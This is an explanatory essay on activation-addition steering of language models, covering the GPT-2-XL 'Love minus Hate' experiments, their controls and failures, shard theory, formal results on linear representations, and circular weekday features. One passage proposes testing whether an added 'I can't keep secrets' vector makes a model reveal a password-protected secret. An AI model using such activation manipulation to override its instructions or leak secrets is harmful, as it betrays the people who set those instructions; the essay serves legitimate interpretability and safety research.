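# What activation addition shows about linear representations in language models

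## The GPT-2-XL steering experiments and how their authors read them

Activation addition, or ActAdd, is a method for changing what a language model writes by adding numbers to its internal state while it runs. The alignment researcher Alex Turner and a small team introduced it in May 2023 with experiments on GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. In the best-known experiment, they recorded the model's internal state on the word "Love", subtracted its state on the word "Hate", and added five times the difference to its state as it processed the prompt "I hate you because". The model continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." without the addition, and with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." when the difference was added.

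Turner's team reasoned that if adding the same vector makes many different texts more loving, the model probably represents love and hate along a direction in its activation space. They also saw the results as support for a theory of how networks hold goals. Both inferences go beyond what the team observed, and the experiments provide a good deal of evidence about how far.

GPT-2-XL is a transformer with 48 layers. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's embedding, a list of 1,600 numbers. Each layer takes these lists as input, moves information between token positions through a mechanism called attention, does further computation, and adds the result to the lists. The running total at each position is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and position are called activations. After the last layer, the model turns the final total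 into a probability for every possible next token.

A list of 1,600 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 1,600 dimensions. Since layers pass information along by adding to a shared total, one might guess that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in that space. More loving text would then have activations further along the "love" direction, whatever else the text is about. Researchers call the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions the linear representation hypothesis. The idea is older than transformers. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that in a simple network's word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Stated this way, the hypothesis is still loose, and "linear" has three different senses in the formal theory.

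### How ActAdd works

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, set the method out as a short algorithm. Choose two prompts, p₊ with the property you want and p₋ with its opposite. Run the model on each, and record the activations h₊ and h₋ that enter some layer. The difference h₊ − h₋ is the steering vector. Now run the model on the user's prompt, stop at the same layer, and replace the activations h with

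h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where the injection coefficient c sets the strength. The remaining layers then run as usual. Turner's name for the whole family of methods that control a model by changing its activations at run time is activation engineering. Others had steered language models with added vectors before, but they had searched for those vectors by optimization. ActAdd needs only two prompts, a layer and a coefficient.

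The team injected the "Love" minus "Hate" vector before layer 6 with c = +5. Every prompt begins with a special marker at position 0, and since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the activations there are the same for both prompts and cancel. GPT-2 reads "Love" as one token but splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so the team padded "Love" with a space. The steering vector therefore has two parts. The first is the activations on "Love" minus those on "H", added at the position of "I" in the user's prompt. The second is the activations on the space minus those on "ate", added at the position of "hate". Later layers carry the effect to the words that follow. Calling the vector "the love direction" is slightly imprecise, because its two parts are different vectors at different positions.

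When the team added "Love" without subtracting a counterbalancing prompt, the completions were rather unloving, even at coefficient +10. They found that subtracting such a prompt better preserved the model's abilities, perhaps because it removes whatever "Love" shares with any other short prompt.

The team openly reported selecting their examples, which partly explains how impressive the examples look. They picked the opening example as the best of 30 samples because they wanted a striking change of sentiment without profanity. For the other demonstrations, they picked the best of 3. They also tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that worked, though this often took only minutes. They left one of twelve planned demonstrations out of the paper because its first three samples were unusually weak. To check their sampling settings, they asked an outside researcher to choose settings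 without knowing theirs, reran the demonstrations, and got the same effects.

Measurements on larger samples support the examples, but to different degrees. With a "weddings" vector at the best layer, Turner and colleagues found wedding-related words in over 90% of completions, against about 2% without steering. They also tested whether a "Love" minus "Hate" vector would make two newer models continue negative film reviews positively. The rate of positive continuations rose from 44.5% to 56.4% for OPT and from 41.7% to 66.9% for LLaMA-3, though the steered text was less fluent. Both effects are real, but the second vector only made positive continuations more likely, which is far from the clean reversal in the opening example.

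### The controls

To test whether any large disturbance would change the text, the team added random vectors scaled to the size of the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at coefficient +1. The completions hardly changed. Across dozens of prompts, the random vectors changed the model's next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did, but they did not push the text towards any topic or mood that the team could see. The team concluded that GPT-2-XL is robust to generic noise but responds to particular directions.

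A difference in size weakens the comparison between the anger vector and random vectors. The anger vector produces angry text at a coefficient of +10, where it is nearly ten times as large as the activations it is added to. Random vectors of that size noticeably changed the output (the model began to refer to Shrek as "she"), although the text stayed coherent. So size alone does not produce anger, but random vectors had little effect only at the smaller size.

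The team also tested whether steering only adds the equivalent of extra words to the prompt. If it did, the useful part of the anger vector would be the difference between the token embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", and the early layers would contribute nothing. But when they added that difference directly at layer 20, the completions were no angrier than normal. When they took the difference from just before layer 2 and added it at layer 20, the text was sometimes angrier. Scaling that difference up to the proper size helped further, but it never matched the vector recorded at layer 20. The layers in between must compute something that the steering depends on.

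The team then compared steering with inserting the word itself. They divided the perplexity after each intervention by the perplexity before it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so a ratio below 1 means the intervention made the text more likely.

| | Steering with "weddings" | Prepending the word "weddings" |
|---|---|---|
| Wedding-related sentences | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

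Steering and inserting the word "weddings" improved the model's predictions on wedding text about equally, but only the inserted word made its predictions worse on other text. This is good evidence that the two methods work differently, but not that steering is better than prompting, since nobody who wanted wedding text would simply type "weddings" in front of an unrelated sentence. The researchers made the same point.

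The injection layer also matters. When injected before layer 9, the "weddings" vector made sentences about the shipping industry harder to predict, which the team described as breaking the model a little. Between layers 10 and 17, it made wedding sentences easier to predict without affecting the shipping sentences. A vector for "worst", tested on restaurant reviews, was less selective. It lowered perplexity most on negative reviews, as hoped, but also lowered it on neutral and positive ones.

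### Where it failed

The team spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make the model write in French and found none. The vector for "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced English sentences in which an "appelle" was a mare. A reader later got the model to write in French using vectors built from sentences that start in English and finish in French, so the failure was due at least as much to the choice of prompts as to the model.

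Other failures are harder to dismiss. The "Anger" minus "Calm" vector works, but the lower-case version has little effect, even at the same coefficient. The team checked whether the lower-case vector was too small and found that it was not. If ActAdd were finding the model's single direction for anger, changing the capitals (and the leading space that GPT-2 attaches to many words) should not matter this much. Small variations on a vector that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also failed, for reasons nobody identified. An attempt to add a rule that the model should say a special phrase after the word "goose" produced gibberish.

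Some vectors also failed to carry over to other models. On Llama-13B, Turner and colleagues reproduced the love and praise effects, but the anger vector, the Eiffel Tower vector and a vector meant to discourage mentions of injuries all failed. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) later compared seven ways of writing the contrasting prompts. All seven shifted the model's behaviour in the intended direction on average, but even within a single behaviour the effect varied widely from sample to sample and often went in the opposite direction.

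### The argument for linear features

Before ActAdd, the usual evidence that a model represents something linearly came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that researchers train to read a concept from activations. For example, a probe might predict from the activations before layer 6 whether the next word will be loving. Turner's team saw three weaknesses in this method. The model may never use the information the probe reads. The probe may have learned to detect something that only correlates with love in the training examples. Researchers also have to supply labelled examples.

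Steering, they argued, gives stronger evidence, because it intervenes. Add the vector and the completions become more loving, so whatever the vector changes must feed into the output. Aryan Bhatt put the result in a formula. Let f be the part of the model up to layer 6 and g the rest, so that the normal output on input x is g(f(x)). The experiments show that

g(f(Love) − f(Hate) + f(x))

resembles g(f(x)) but is more loving. Bhatt concluded that a particular direction corresponds to love and hate, and that it stays the same across a broad class of inputs.

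The argument is strong because the difference f(Love) − f(Hate) does not depend on x. Nobody tuned it to the prompt "I hate you because", and the model was never trained on sums of activations from separate runs. The team also considered it significant that they had found the vectors without optimization. A search procedure can exploit any quirk that produces the desired output, whereas a difference between two prompts can only work if the space already has some suitable structure. This second point is somewhat weaker than it appears, because the team chose prompt pairs by trial and error, which is a mild form of search.

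But the formula describes what happens when someone adds a vector, not whether the model moves its own activations along the same direction when it writes loving text without an added vector. The team acknowledged in a footnote that "there need not be a 'wedding' feature direction" in GPT-2-XL. They said they had observed only that certain additions reliably produce text that seems to people to be more about weddings, which could happen in many ways. This is much more cautious than their main text, which claimed that the results gave strong evidence of feature linearity.

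Some of the team's own measurements support the footnote. If a concept were simply a position along a line, raising the coefficient should give more of the concept and lowering it should give less. The team varied the coefficient of the "weddings" vector at layer 16 from −1 to +4 and found the effect "saturating and unidirectional". The benefit on wedding text levelled off as the coefficient grew, with damage to other abilities beyond +3, and the effect ran in only one direction. Very large coefficients behave more strangely, and the team could not explain why some of them work. The levelling off is compatible with the simple picture, since the line could have a limit at each end, but the one-way effect suggests that later layers respond to the addition in some way more complicated than measuring a position along a line.

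Another experiment added only part of a wedding vector, starting with its first 160 entries, then 320, and so on up to all 1,600. A truncated vector can keep most of its original direction. If the entries are of similar size throughout, keeping a fraction p of them gives a vector whose cosine with the original is √p, or about 0.84 for 70% of the entries. Turner had put a 75% probability on the experiment failing, reasoning that a truncated vector should point in a quite different direction. Oddly, on one prompt, 70% of the vector produced more wedding words than the whole vector. The team offered an explanation they called speculative, and admitted that it did not cover this result.

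In a December 2024 note, Turner wrote that the 2023 results had hinted at another possibility, that language models can process several prompts at once in the same activations. He had dropped the idea as too hard to test, but a newer paper had since confirmed that a model can run multiple completions in parallel. If something like this happens in ActAdd, part of what looks like movement along a "love" direction may be the model continuing a blend of prompts.

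### Switching goals on and off

The second reading came from shard theory, which Turner had helped to develop. According to this theory, training gives a network many pieces of motivation, or shards, rather than one overarching goal. Each shard becomes active only in certain contexts. For example, a request might activate a shard for helping, and an insult might activate one for self-defence.

Julian Schulz explained why this would make steering powerful. A network's weights, which stay fixed after training, hold its general behaviour, while its activations hold information about the present situation. If the network had a single fixed goal, one would expect that goal to be in the weights, where changing the activations would not affect it. If the situation instead determines which goal is active, the activations must hold that information, and changing them could change the goal. Schulz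 added that it might be harder to steer a network towards a goal for which it has no shard.

Turner's example was a network that had learned to move through mazes to find cheese. He and his colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations on a maze without cheese from its activations on the same maze with cheese. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activations, the network ignored the cheese. Turner then made a "top-right vector" from mazes with and without an extended path to the top-right corner, and found that adding it drew the network to that corner in a range of mazes. Both vectors had their effects when applied together. He called them "motivational vectors" and conjectured that equally simple techniques could deeply change many properties that matter for alignment, without retraining.

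Each maze vector also worked with only one sign. Adding the cheese vector had little effect, and so did subtracting the top-right vector. Doubling the top-right vector did not strengthen its effect.

For a language model, Turner gave three conditions that would together suffice for steering to trigger, say, a motivation to be helpful:

1. The weights must already contain circuitry for helpfulness.
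2. There must be a direction that engages this circuitry more strongly when added, without much disturbing the network's other abilities.
3. There must be a pair of inputs whose activations differ mainly along that direction.

He concluded from the first condition that steering cannot fully replace training. He thought the second was probably true if shard theory is true, and the third was probably true if the second is. The hard part would be finding the right pair of inputs.

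This argument gives a reason to expect steering to work if shard theory is true, but successful steering is much weaker evidence for shard theory. A network with one fixed goal would also change its behaviour if someone altered its representation of the situation. For example, subtracting the cheese vector makes the network behave as if no cheese were there, which could mean that it no longer has cheese as a goal or that it no longer detects the cheese. Turner's team suspected that they had changed an ability in this case and a goal in the case of the top-right corner, but even the second result might occur because the network wrongly detects an open path. Inferring a changed goal is even harder in GPT-2-XL, where an increase in wedding words shows a change of topic, and further evidence is needed to show a change in the model's goal.

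Tristan Hume suggested a sharper test, in which researchers would tell a capable model to keep a secret unless someone gives a password, check that it does, and then see whether adding an "I can't keep secrets" vector makes it reveal the secret. Turner gave a 65% chance that a competent team could manage this within eight months of research.

The team first called their technique "algebraic value editing". Thomas Kwa considered the work the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment he had seen, but he objected to the name as pretentious. "We don't even know what values are!" he wrote. The only link he saw between the method and values was that it changes something that context activates, which he thought far too broad. Turner replied that he had phased out the name for that reason, keeping it only for the code repository and some prediction markets.

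### What the team has said since

Turner and colleagues begin their main argument with what they call an elicitation overhang, meaning that models have abilities nobody knows how to bring out. They imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. It might have the machinery for eloquent mathematics, but no prompt would produce any, because a model that predicts its training data well would rate such text as improbable. Steering might activate the machinery for eloquence and the machinery for mathematics at the same time.

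After Kwa's objection they changed the name but kept most of the idea, and their older readings still appear later in the paper. In the discussion they write that ActAdd gives "stronger, experimental evidence of feature linearity" than probes do, because it shows that models use the information. They limit the causal claim to the contexts they examined. They also speculate that ActAdd changes the model's "currently active mixture of goals and priorities", and in an appendix they repeat the suggestion that the active goal depends more on short-lived activations than on weights.

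Turner's later results on steering as a practical tool were discouraging. At Google DeepMind, he and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors for the Gemini 1.5 models with BiDPO, a method that optimizes a vector to favour correct answers over incorrect ones. On the first version of Gemini 1.5, the vectors raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by more than 10%. On a newer version, which was better at learning from examples in the prompt, the steered model scored 92.6%, while the same model with 256 worked examples in its prompt scored 95%. They ended the project and described the result as "largely negative". They had turned to BiDPO because early evidence suggested that a close relative of ActAdd, which averages activation differences over many examples, had stopped working between Gemini 1.0 and 1.5. A vector can follow a real direction in the model and still raise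 scores less than a good prompt does, so these results count against the usefulness of steering more than against linearity.

Turner has had less to report on shard theory. One critic complained that it was just a new name for the common assumption that networks are bundles of heuristics, and not even a hypothesis. Turner answered that he had more to write but had burned out, partly because people kept telling him they already knew it. He also said that further theory had come to seem less important when he had not yet confirmed some of his basic suspicions in real systems. Others have mixed opinions of the theory. In a later forum discussion, *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one participant called it useful for describing current networks but "incomplete in some really important ways", and said that its applications so far had probably caused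 more mistakes than progress.

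## What the formal theory proves about adding a vector

Turner's team went from the effect of an added vector to a claim about how the model represents love and hate. How far that step holds depends on what "linear representation" means. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found researchers using the phrase in three senses:

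- **Subspace:** the differences between paired words, such as "woman" minus "man" and "queen" minus "king", all lie along one direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept's value from the activations.
- **Intervention:** adding a suitable vector changes the concept's value and leaves other concepts alone.

ActAdd offers evidence for linear representation in the third sense. Park and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the three senses are connected. Their proofs cover only the model's last step, where it turns an activation into probabilities for the next word.

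### Why the response is linear at the last step

Call the final activation λ. The model also holds an unembedding vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and it gives each word a probability proportional to exp(λ·γ). Take two words with unembedding vectors γ₁ and γ₀. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the constant that makes all the probabilities sum to one, which leaves

log [P(word 1) / P(word 0)] = λ·(γ₁ − γ₀)

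The left-hand side is the log-odds between the two words. Now add c times a vector v to the activation:

(λ + cv)·(γ₁ − γ₀) = λ·(γ₁ − γ₀) + c v·(γ₁ − γ₀)

The log-odds change by c times v·(γ₁ − γ₀). If that dot product is 5 and c is 0.4, the addition raises the log-odds by 2, which multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. A 20% chance of "queen" over "king" would rise to about 65%, then to 93% after a second addition of the same size and 99% after a third. Because the log-odds change linearly with c, the probability follows an S-shaped curve, so a linear representation would produce some levelling off at high coefficients.

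This derivation holds for every pair of words and every vector v, including a random one, so a linear response at the last step is no evidence that v represents anything. It leaves open whether a single v has a positive dot product with every pair of words that differ in some concept, and a dot product of zero with pairs that differ in something else.

### From pairs of words to concepts

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can vary while everything else stays the same. They specify it with counterfactual pairs of words, which differ only in that concept. The concept male⇒female, for example, has pairs such as ("man", "woman") and ("king", "queen"), and the arrow points to the end that counts as positive. A concept W has a direction γ̄_W in the space of unembedding vectors if, for every pair, the second word's vector minus the first's is a positive multiple of γ̄_W.

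The measurement theorem follows at once. If the next word must be one of a pair, the log-odds of the second word over the first are

s λ·γ̄_W, with s > 0

γ̄_W works as a linear probe because its direction is the same for every pair, even though the scale s can vary. A probe trained to detect French might also learn to detect men if the French texts in its training set were mostly about men, but a direction built from word pairs would not.

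Intervention needs one more idea. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of each other. English⇒French and male⇒female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not. The steering direction for W, written λ̄_W, is the direction in which the final activation moves between contexts that differ only in W, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park and colleagues showed that it must satisfy

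λ̄_W·γ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is causally separable from W. Put these into the log-odds formula and the intervention theorem drops out. As c grows, adding cλ̄_W makes "queen" steadily more likely relative to "king", while "roi" keeps exactly the same odds against "king".

The probe direction γ̄_W and the steering direction λ̄_W are in general different vectors. Converting one to the other requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles, and training does not determine which inner product to use. The training loss depends on the vectors only through the products λ·γ. Multiplying the first coordinate of every unembedding vector by ten and dividing the first coordinate of every final activation by ten leaves the model's predictions unchanged but changes the angles between its unembedding vectors. The predictions also stay the same under any other invertible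 linear transformation of the unembedding vectors, given a compensating change to the activations. The ordinary cosine similarity between two concept directions therefore has no guaranteed meaning.

Park and colleagues proposed choosing an inner product under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. With this "causal inner product", one vector serves for both measuring and steering. To find such a product they assumed that the value of one concept in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary carries little information about the value of a separable one (learning that the word is French hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman). That still leaves as many free parameters as the space has dimensions. They had no principle for setting them and took the simplest option,

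⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ′

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. The steering direction is then Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, which anyone can compute from a list of word pairs without running the model on a single prompt.

### The tests on LLaMA-2

The team tested the theory on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, capital cities and translations, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. For each pair, they estimated the concept's direction from the other pairs, then measured how closely the difference between the held-out pair's words aligned with it. For 26 of the concepts, these differences aligned with the direction much better than the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words did. The exception was thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". The alignment is the team's best evidence for linear representation because it doesn't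 follow from the arithmetic alone.

Another experiment tested whether a direction can be used to measure a concept in text. A French⇒Spanish direction built only from translated words separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, but the male⇒female direction did not.

The intervention experiment added the male⇒female steering vector in 15 contexts that the model would otherwise continue with "king". The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rose, and those of "King" over "king" did not change. This result is less informative than it looks because, by the formula above, the size of the shift depends only on the steering vector and the two unembedding vectors, so it has to be the same in all 15 contexts.

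The theorem compares only the two words within a pair, so it does not determine which word the model ranks first after the addition. For "Long live the", the top word was "king" with no addition, "Queen" at a strength of 0.1, and "queen" from 0.2 upwards. By 0.3, "king" had left the top five. The top word was not always "queen" in other contexts. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", it ended up as "woman". "The prince matured and eventually became the" did reach "queen", but at 0.2 its top token was "em", presumably the start of "emperor" or "empress".

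Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain such detours. A word's log-probability changes with c at a rate equal to v·γ for that word minus the average of v·γ over the model's current predictions. Steering shifts the predictions towards words with high v·γ, so the average rises and eventually exceeds the value for nearly every word. In a simplified model, they proved that most words' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall, with words outside the target concept peaking earlier than words within it. They saw the same rise and fall in real language models. They also proved that, in a model that has learned its training data perfectly, any small amount of steering makes predictions worse on average.

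The claim that separable concepts are orthogonal faces a stronger objection. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) argued that orthogonality results from a follow-up study of categories and hierarchies are trivially true in spaces this large. They added that rescaling by Cov(γ)⁻¹ makes almost everything almost orthogonal, whether or not the concepts are separable. The same concern applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which covers 28 bilingual contrasts in three models and found language concepts largely separable under this inner product. The objection does not affect the finding that held-out word pairs share a direction, which Park and colleagues had tested against random pairs.

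Park and colleagues were surprised to find that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were also nearly orthogonal under ordinary geometry. Jiang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. The next-word objective does not determine the geometry, but in their model gradient descent favours linear representations in which independent concepts are almost at right angles. The tendency is not universal, since ordinary geometry failed to reflect meaning in Gemma-2B.

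### Adding a vector earlier in the network

Park and colleagues state that they do not address the activations of intermediate layers. A vector added before layer 6 of GPT-2-XL still passes through 42 nonlinear layers, so the theorem does not cover the "Love" minus "Hate" experiment. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this mismatch exists across the whole field. The proofs concern the last layer, but experimenters keep finding that probes and steering work best in the middle layers, and nobody has explained why.

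When cv is added at the last step, the slope is v·(γ₁ − γ₀) for every prompt. When it is added at layer 6, the response is still roughly linear if c is small enough, because almost any smooth function is roughly linear over a small change. But the slope then depends on what the remaining layers do with that particular prompt, so it could be steep for one prompt, flat for another and negative for a third. The comparison of seven prompt formats found that steering vectors do often push individual samples the wrong way.

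Very strong steering departs from the formula in another way because transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before each computation, including the final one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the strength of a vector added at every token position keeps increasing, the output stops depending on the prompt and converges on the words that the vector alone makes most likely. ActAdd changes only the first few positions, so this result does not directly apply to it.

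Whether log-odds rise in a straight line when the vector goes in at a middle layer is thus an empirical matter. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model whether it would say various statements typical of, for example, a psychopathic or narcissistic persona. Before each question they placed N examples of answers in character, up to 128, and they added a steering vector for the persona at strength m. They assumed that the model holds its belief in the persona linearly, which implies that steering shifts the log-odds by a constant amount per unit of strength. With a further term for the examples, the log-odds of an answer in character become

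am + b + kNᵖ

where a, b, k and p are fitted numbers and p is below 1, because each new example counts for less than the last. In their terms, steering changes the model's prior belief and the examples supply evidence.

Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had a 0.98 correlation with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples the model would need before it switched to the persona at a given steering strength.

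The response was linear for steering strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two, but not beyond those ranges. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. The formula also describes averages over many questions better than single answers, which is consistent with the variation between prompts described above. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that belief may be linear only in part of the activation space. Their result makes a linear representation more plausible at the layers where steering worked, but many nonlinear systems would also respond linearly over a limited range.

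### Writing a concept and reading it

Park and colleagues needed a special inner product to make the steering direction and the probe direction coincide. Two papers from 2026 examine what happens without one.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split the hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of vectors a₁, a₂ and so on, each multiplied by the strength of one feature. Linear accessibility adds the requirement that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with the activation approximately recovers that feature's strength. Suppose there are m possible features and at most k are present in any one text. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If decoding must use linear probes, the number of dimensions required grows almost as fast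 as k² log(m/k), so doubling k nearly quadruples it.

The reason is that a probe for "cat" must not pick up interference from the vector for "happy", so b_cat has to be nearly orthogonal to a_happy. Park and colleagues derived the same kind of condition for steering. The vectors a_cat and a_happy need not be orthogonal to each other. Steering adds a multiple of some aᵢ, so even a steering vector that worked perfectly would not show that a linear probe could recover the concept.

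*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they count as the same. For example, they can differ on whether two models represent a concept in the same way if one model's activations are a stretched copy of the other's. A claim that word pairs share a direction remains true under any invertible linear transformation. A claim about angles remains true only under rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, and a claim about lengths only under rotations and reflections. Steering vectors and probes also transform differently. If one coordinate of the activations is stretched tenfold, a steering vector needs ten times as much of that coordinate to have the same effect, while a probe's weight on it must be a tenth as large to give the same output.

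This affects how steering experiments can be compared. ActAdd leaves its vectors at their original length, whereas Contrastive Activation Addition normalizes them across behaviours, so a coefficient of 5 means different things in the two methods. Turner's comparison with random vectors of equal size also assumes a way of measuring size. Yao and colleagues accept the objection that a trained model has one particular geometry, and that this is a fact about it like any other, but they argue that anyone generalizing from such a fact must show that it is stable across training runs, which researchers rarely do.

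### When concepts overlap

Under the intervention theorem, steering has no side effects if the steering direction is exactly orthogonal to every separable concept. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that real models cannot meet this condition. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so if a model has more than d independent concepts, their directions cannot all be orthogonal to each other.

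The cylinder model still treats concepts as directions, and it describes how their overlap affects a single prompt. An axis runs from the prompt's present activation to one that would express the target concept fluently. A steering vector estimated from other prompts has a part along this axis and a sideways part, which mixes the target concept with others. The sideways part helps the target concept appear if that concept outweighs the others in the mixture, and otherwise delays or suppresses it. The "cylinder" is the axis together with the plane of sideways directions around it, which divides into helpful and unhelpful sectors. Knowing the axis is enough to measure the size of the sideways part but not to determine its sector, because when concepts outnumber dimensions, many different mixtures of concepts add up to the same axis.

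Gao and colleagues tested this with 100 concepts on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2 7B. When they shrank the sideways part, the target concept appeared only at higher steering strengths, but the text also stayed coherent for longer. This trade-off supports their theory fairly directly. They also found that prompts with similar axes did not respond to steering in similar ways (correlation −0.034). The lack of correlation is weaker support, since any theory in which something besides the axis matters would predict it.

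Their counting argument proves that some overlap between concepts is unavoidable, but not that there is enough to explain why steering fails on particular prompts. A layer with d dimensions can hold at most d exactly orthogonal directions, but Garg and colleagues showed that the number of features it can hold with only slight interference grows exponentially with d, as long as few are present at once. The actual amount of overlap depends on how a given model arranges its concepts.

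## Experiments on the shape of representations

The formal theory treats a concept as a contrast between two ends, such as male and female. But the seven days of the week form a cycle with no ends, so a straight line would have to put Sunday far from Monday. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched for concepts that a model stores in two or more dimensions. They found that the smallest GPT-2 model and Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, both arrange the days in a circle.

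### When a feature needs two dimensions

Any two unrelated one-dimensional features make a two-dimensional one if you lump them together, so the definition has to exclude such cases. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into parts a and b in one of two ways:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of places are roughly like this.
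- **Mixture:** the feature combines distributions that never occur together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions. An example is a set of dog breeds with a separate axis for each breed.

A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes makes its coordinates independent or places a large share of its points in a lower-dimensional space. Points spread evenly around a circle are an example. However you rotate the axes, knowing the horizontal coordinate narrows the vertical one to two values, and no straight line contains a large share of the points.

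Real activations are noisy, so the team measured the degree of each property. The separability index is the least information that one coordinate gives about the other across all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. A good candidate has a high separability index and a low mixture index.

The team looked for candidates using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large learned dictionary. Two vectors are enough to describe a circle, but most points on it would then need both, and the training penalizes using many vectors at once. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many vectors around the circle. Since neighbouring vectors point in similar directions, grouping the dictionary by cosine similarity should put them together. The team rebuilt the activations from one group at a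 time and scored the clouds of points. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 in GPT-2. The team had already picked these out by eye, and could not say why it found so few other multi-dimensional features that people can interpret.

To test whether models use the circles, the team gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125.

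The team then intervened on the activation at the word "Monday" or "January". They found the plane in which the activations best fitted a circle, moved the activation to the point where a different day or month should be, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers of both models, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the log-odds of the new answer over the original averaged 2.58, or about 13 to 1. With the plane that the autoencoder had found, the average was 2.01. When the team tried points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

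This is good evidence that the circle's plane can determine which day the model starts from. The experiment does not show that the model normally relies on that plane alone, because the team averaged out the rest of the activation.

### In what sense a circle is linear

Engels and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and that an activation is a sum of a few such representations. They dispute only the first, which their circular representations contradict. In a footnote, they accept that these circles are "linear" in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and "non-linear" only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

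Their work led Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, to clarify his definition of a linear representation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), he admitted that an earlier version had confused being one-dimensional with behaving linearly. He now calls a representation linear if it has two properties. The first, composition as addition, means the model represents several features at once by adding their vectors. The second, intensity as scaling, means a stronger instance of a feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

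A circle can have both properties if each day has its own ray from the centre and moving outwards along that ray gives more of that day. GPT-2's circles roughly fit this description, since the points in each group vary most in intensity, which makes the whole shape closer to a cone.

Olah argued that successful probing and steering support linearity in this sense, whether or not features are one-dimensional. The argument also applies to ActAdd. If adding a vector makes text more loving, the vector may lie along the model's only direction for love, or along one ray among many on a curved surface.

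### Adding one day

The difference matters when a vector is supposed to change a value by a fixed step. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0° and each day 51.4° after the last. Then

Tuesday − Monday = (0.62, 0.78) − (1, 0) = (−0.38, 0.78)

Adding this vector to Monday gives Tuesday exactly. Friday is at 205.7°, or (−0.90, −0.43), and adding the same vector gives (−1.28, 0.35). That point is at about 165°, and the day nearest to it is Thursday.

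| Starting day | Angle before | Angle after | Nearest day after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 51° | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 51° | 81° | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 103° | 109° | Wednesday |
| Thursday | 154° | 136° | Thursday |
| Friday | 206° | 165° | Thursday |
| Saturday | 257° | 198° | Friday |
| Sunday | 309° | 0° | Monday |

The vector moves three days forward, leaves two where they are and moves two backward. Someone who tested it only on Monday would see perfect steering and might conclude that the model has a direction for "one day later". Increasing the coefficient does not help, because every day eventually ends up near 116°, which is closest to Wednesday. Averaging the step over all seven days does not help either, since the seven steps add up to zero. A rotation by 51.4° would work for every day, but adding a fixed vector cannot produce that rotation.

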